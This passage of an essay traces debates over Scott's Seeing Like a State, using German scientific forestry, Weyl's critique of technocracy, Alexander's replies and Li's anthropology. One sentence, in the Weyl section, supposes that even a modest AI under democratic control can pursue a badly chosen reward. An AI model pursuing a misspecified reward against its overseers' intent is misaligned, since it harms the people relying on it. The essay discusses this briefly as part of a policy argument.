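Another objection is that people may not want to live by metis. A family on a small tropical plot may know which beans to plant beside which maize and still hope their children get government jobs, because a bad guess at planting time can leave them hungry months later. Similarly, a plantation in rows may be ugly, but its owner can predict its yield far better than that of a natural forest. One user replied that the planted forests decline over time.

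Both sides are partly right about the trees. Foresters could forecast the first crop fairly accurately, which was worth a great deal to a treasury. But uniform spruce is more predictable only in ordinary years, as the storm, drought and beetles after 2018 showed. The plantations also made life more predictable for the crown but less predictable for villagers who needed leaves for bedding. This is consistent with Scott, who says that officials wanted steady revenue, but it counts against Rao, who attributes the wish for order to anxiety and a failure to understand.

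### The arsonist

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that the authoritarian state matters most of Scott's four conditions for disaster, and that the book should have been a critique of authoritarianism above all. It compares listing the authoritarian state with the other conditions to explaining a wildfire by dry brush, strong winds and "a committed arsonist." The review also says Scott ignored the Green Revolution, in particular the work of the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug.

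This argument is persuasive about the famines. Force also explains much of what happened to the German villagers, who lost legal rights as well as plants. But it doesn't explain the damage to the soil, since a private owner who planted the same spruce would have done no better. The forest is the case in Scott's book that least needs force to explain it, which may be why readers find it so easy to apply to companies and software.

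The review overstates Scott's view when it says that he considers all order false and all legibility fake. In his replies in Cato Unbound, Scott called the invention of the standard French citizen, with equal rights in place of medieval estates, "surely a great emancipation." He added that it made mass conscription possible under Napoleon.

### Weyl against the technocrats

Glen Weyl, an economist who designs auctions and voting systems, made the most ambitious use of Scott's book against rationalists. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he defined technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods of optimizing social outcomes should make most policy. He called the book "perhaps the definitive treatment" of technocracy's dangers, and gave effective altruism and AI alignment as modern examples.

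Weyl's list of failures includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine, Brasília and the privatization of Eastern Europe's economies after communism. It also includes economists' attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to manage unemployment using its past relationship with inflation, where Weyl quotes Goodhart's law. The essay brings Scott, Goodhart's law and AI alignment into one argument, but it doesn't use the forestry example.

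In addition to the list, Weyl argues that a formal model has to leave things out, because a complete one would be as useless as a map the size of the country. He adds that the people who build models come from a narrow social group and miss things that outsiders know. If they let the public judge only the final results, nobody can correct the plan until the disaster has happened.

Weyl applies this to AI by imagining a "genius dictator alignment problem," in which people try to make a brilliant dictator serve the public. Most democrats would reject the question and ask how to avoid having a dictator. Similarly, Weyl thinks people should worry less about giving a powerful AI the right goals and more about preventing any small group, or any AI, from holding so much power. This is a serious political argument, and it doesn't depend on Scott's work on failed schemes. But it doesn't remove the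 technical problem, because even a modest AI under democratic control can pursue a badly chosen reward.

Every model leaves things out, as does every farmer's rule of thumb, and omissions don't always lead to failure. Weyl mentions "a few great successes" of technocracy and calls them exceptions that prove the rule, but he doesn't count the successes or the failures. The Ukrainian case also fits the argument poorly, because it looks more like the result of tyranny than of an incomplete model. By Weyl's account, Stalin's circle got early warnings of famine, distrusted them, and often punished the people who gave them.

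On LessWrong, a comment under *Why I am not a technocrat* objected that Stalin, Mao and Robert Moses, the official who built highways through New York, are a poor comparison for people who want policy to follow evidence, because all three thought they knew better than experts and had no wish to follow them. Other rationalists were friendlier. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community* called Weyl's critique "pretty good" but noted that he didn't know the community well.

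The German foresters would have been a better example for Weyl than any of these leaders. They were trained in formal methods, collected data and ran trials. They also illustrate one of his best points, that experiments are usually short, so planners optimize whatever they can measure before the experiment ends. For the foresters, that was the first crop. If asked, the villagers could have told them how the leaves were used, but nothing about repeatedly replanting spruce on the same land.

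### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied in January 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. He still liked Scott's book, but worried that everyone analyzed the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and Robert Moses. He proposed other cases and described them in the same ominous language: experts with mathematical models forced vaccines on a hostile population; nine unelected judges overturned the school systems of thousands of small towns to end racial segregation; and bureaucrats covered the United States with a grid of giant roads, despite hundreds of local protests.

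Alexander thought these had mostly gone well. He asked whether Scott had shown that technocratic schemes never work or had collected "man-bites-dog" stories, which are interesting because they are rare. This is the right question, and it also applies to Alexander's 2017 review.

The list is a weaker objection to Scott than it looks. Alexander notes that tens of thousands of people attended rallies against smallpox vaccination in nineteenth-century England. American officials moved highways when protesters were strong enough, usually to places with less political influence. Both societies could resist, so they didn't meet all four of Scott's conditions for disaster. The examples do refute the claim that imposed plans always fail.

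Alexander also complained that "technocracy" combines several separate questions: whether plans come from above or develop from below, whether a fixed rule or somebody's judgment settles a decision, how democratic the government is, whether experts or the public have the last word, and whether planners consult the people affected. Someone could object to an autocrat's plan for a city without objecting to a randomized trial of a medicine.

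Alexander was most interested in the question about rules. He values formulas, which people think of as a crude substitute for judgment, because they are constraining. For example, a rule that divides a state into compact voting districts leaves legislators much less room to favor one party than they would have if they drew the districts by judgment, and anyone can inspect the rule. He also describes research in which a formula for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors' judgment. Doctors who used the formula to supplement their judgment usually still did worse than the formula alone.

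Scott's book contains some evidence against a general distrust of planning. Local measures preserved plenty of local knowledge, but they also let the stronger party cheat. A fixed national measure would have stopped French lords from enlarging the bushel.

Alexander pointed out that the two men even used "legibility" in opposite ways. Weyl wanted the population to be able to understand the experts' designs, including their AI systems, and thought AI researchers mostly neglected this.

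Weyl replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. He conceded that he knew too little about the rationalist community, but pointed out that his essay had used several examples outside the usual three. He also objected that desegregation followed decades of activism by the communities themselves. He said he had nothing against formal rules, which he designed for a living, but wanted designers to explain them in terms that people who think differently could accept.

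Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten that he had been unfair about the examples, and said his real target was a group who call themselves "post-rationalists." He kept his position on desegregation, noting that communism had a popular revolution behind it and that nobody thinks this makes collective farms less technocratic. He argued that Scott's alternative to technocracy was ordinary people living their lives without interference from reformers.

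Reading the story as grounds for a general distrust of planning is too libertarian. Scott ended his book by advising planners to take small, reversible steps, which would be pointless if he wanted them to stop planning. Alexander had a better argument when he worried that people would criticize Brasília and then apply the same criticism to effective altruism or AI research without further evidence.

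Weyl later regretted the tone of the dispute, and wrote in *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (2021) that he had unfairly treated the rationalist community as a symbol of Silicon Valley's power. He still thought many of his substantive criticisms were reasonable, but now saw rationalists as possible allies in limiting the race to build more capable AI.

Readers of the exchange tried to say more exactly where expertise goes wrong. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* suggests that technocratic methods suit physics and medicine but cause trouble when people treat a social system as if it were a physical one. The forests don't fit this explanation well, because the second crop's problems, whatever they were, arose in the soil rather than in a social system.

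A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered the more useful idea that most experts know one field and judge their work by that field's measure. Epidemiologists in charge of a pandemic will do fairly well at reducing deaths but may not notice how many children drop out of school. The foresters overlooked the harm to villagers in the same way. This is a reason to include other people in the decisions, but not to remove the experts.

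Alexander mentioned *Seeing Like a State* in several later posts. In one, on reforms the French had imposed, he wrote that abolishing guilds so that anyone could enter a trade was "kind of obviously good," but he cautioned that the case might show only that open markets work better than closed ones. By January 2026 he was making fun of nerds who get very into Scott's book and dismiss all metrics as high modernist.

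### What schemes do

In *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Li questions Scott's picture of an all-seeing state "up there" whose power spreads outward. Scientists, social reformers and charities also try to govern people, often in the name of improving lives and without an authoritarian state behind them. She also proposes replacing Scott's question of why certain schemes failed with the anthropologist James Ferguson's question of what these schemes do.

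This criticism is aimed at Scott, including his subtitle, though he did say that companies simplify as much as states. It also applies to nearly everyone who retold the forestry story, because they asked why it ended badly. A historian can say what scientific forestry did without settling the argument about the second crop. It brought in revenue, created a profession that other countries copied, and gave officials more say over who could use the woods.

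Li's question avoids the bias toward stories of failure, but a forester deciding what to plant still needs to know whether spruce will do better than the alternatives. That requires records of how both have grown over several rotations, including the plantations that nobody wrote about because they grew well.
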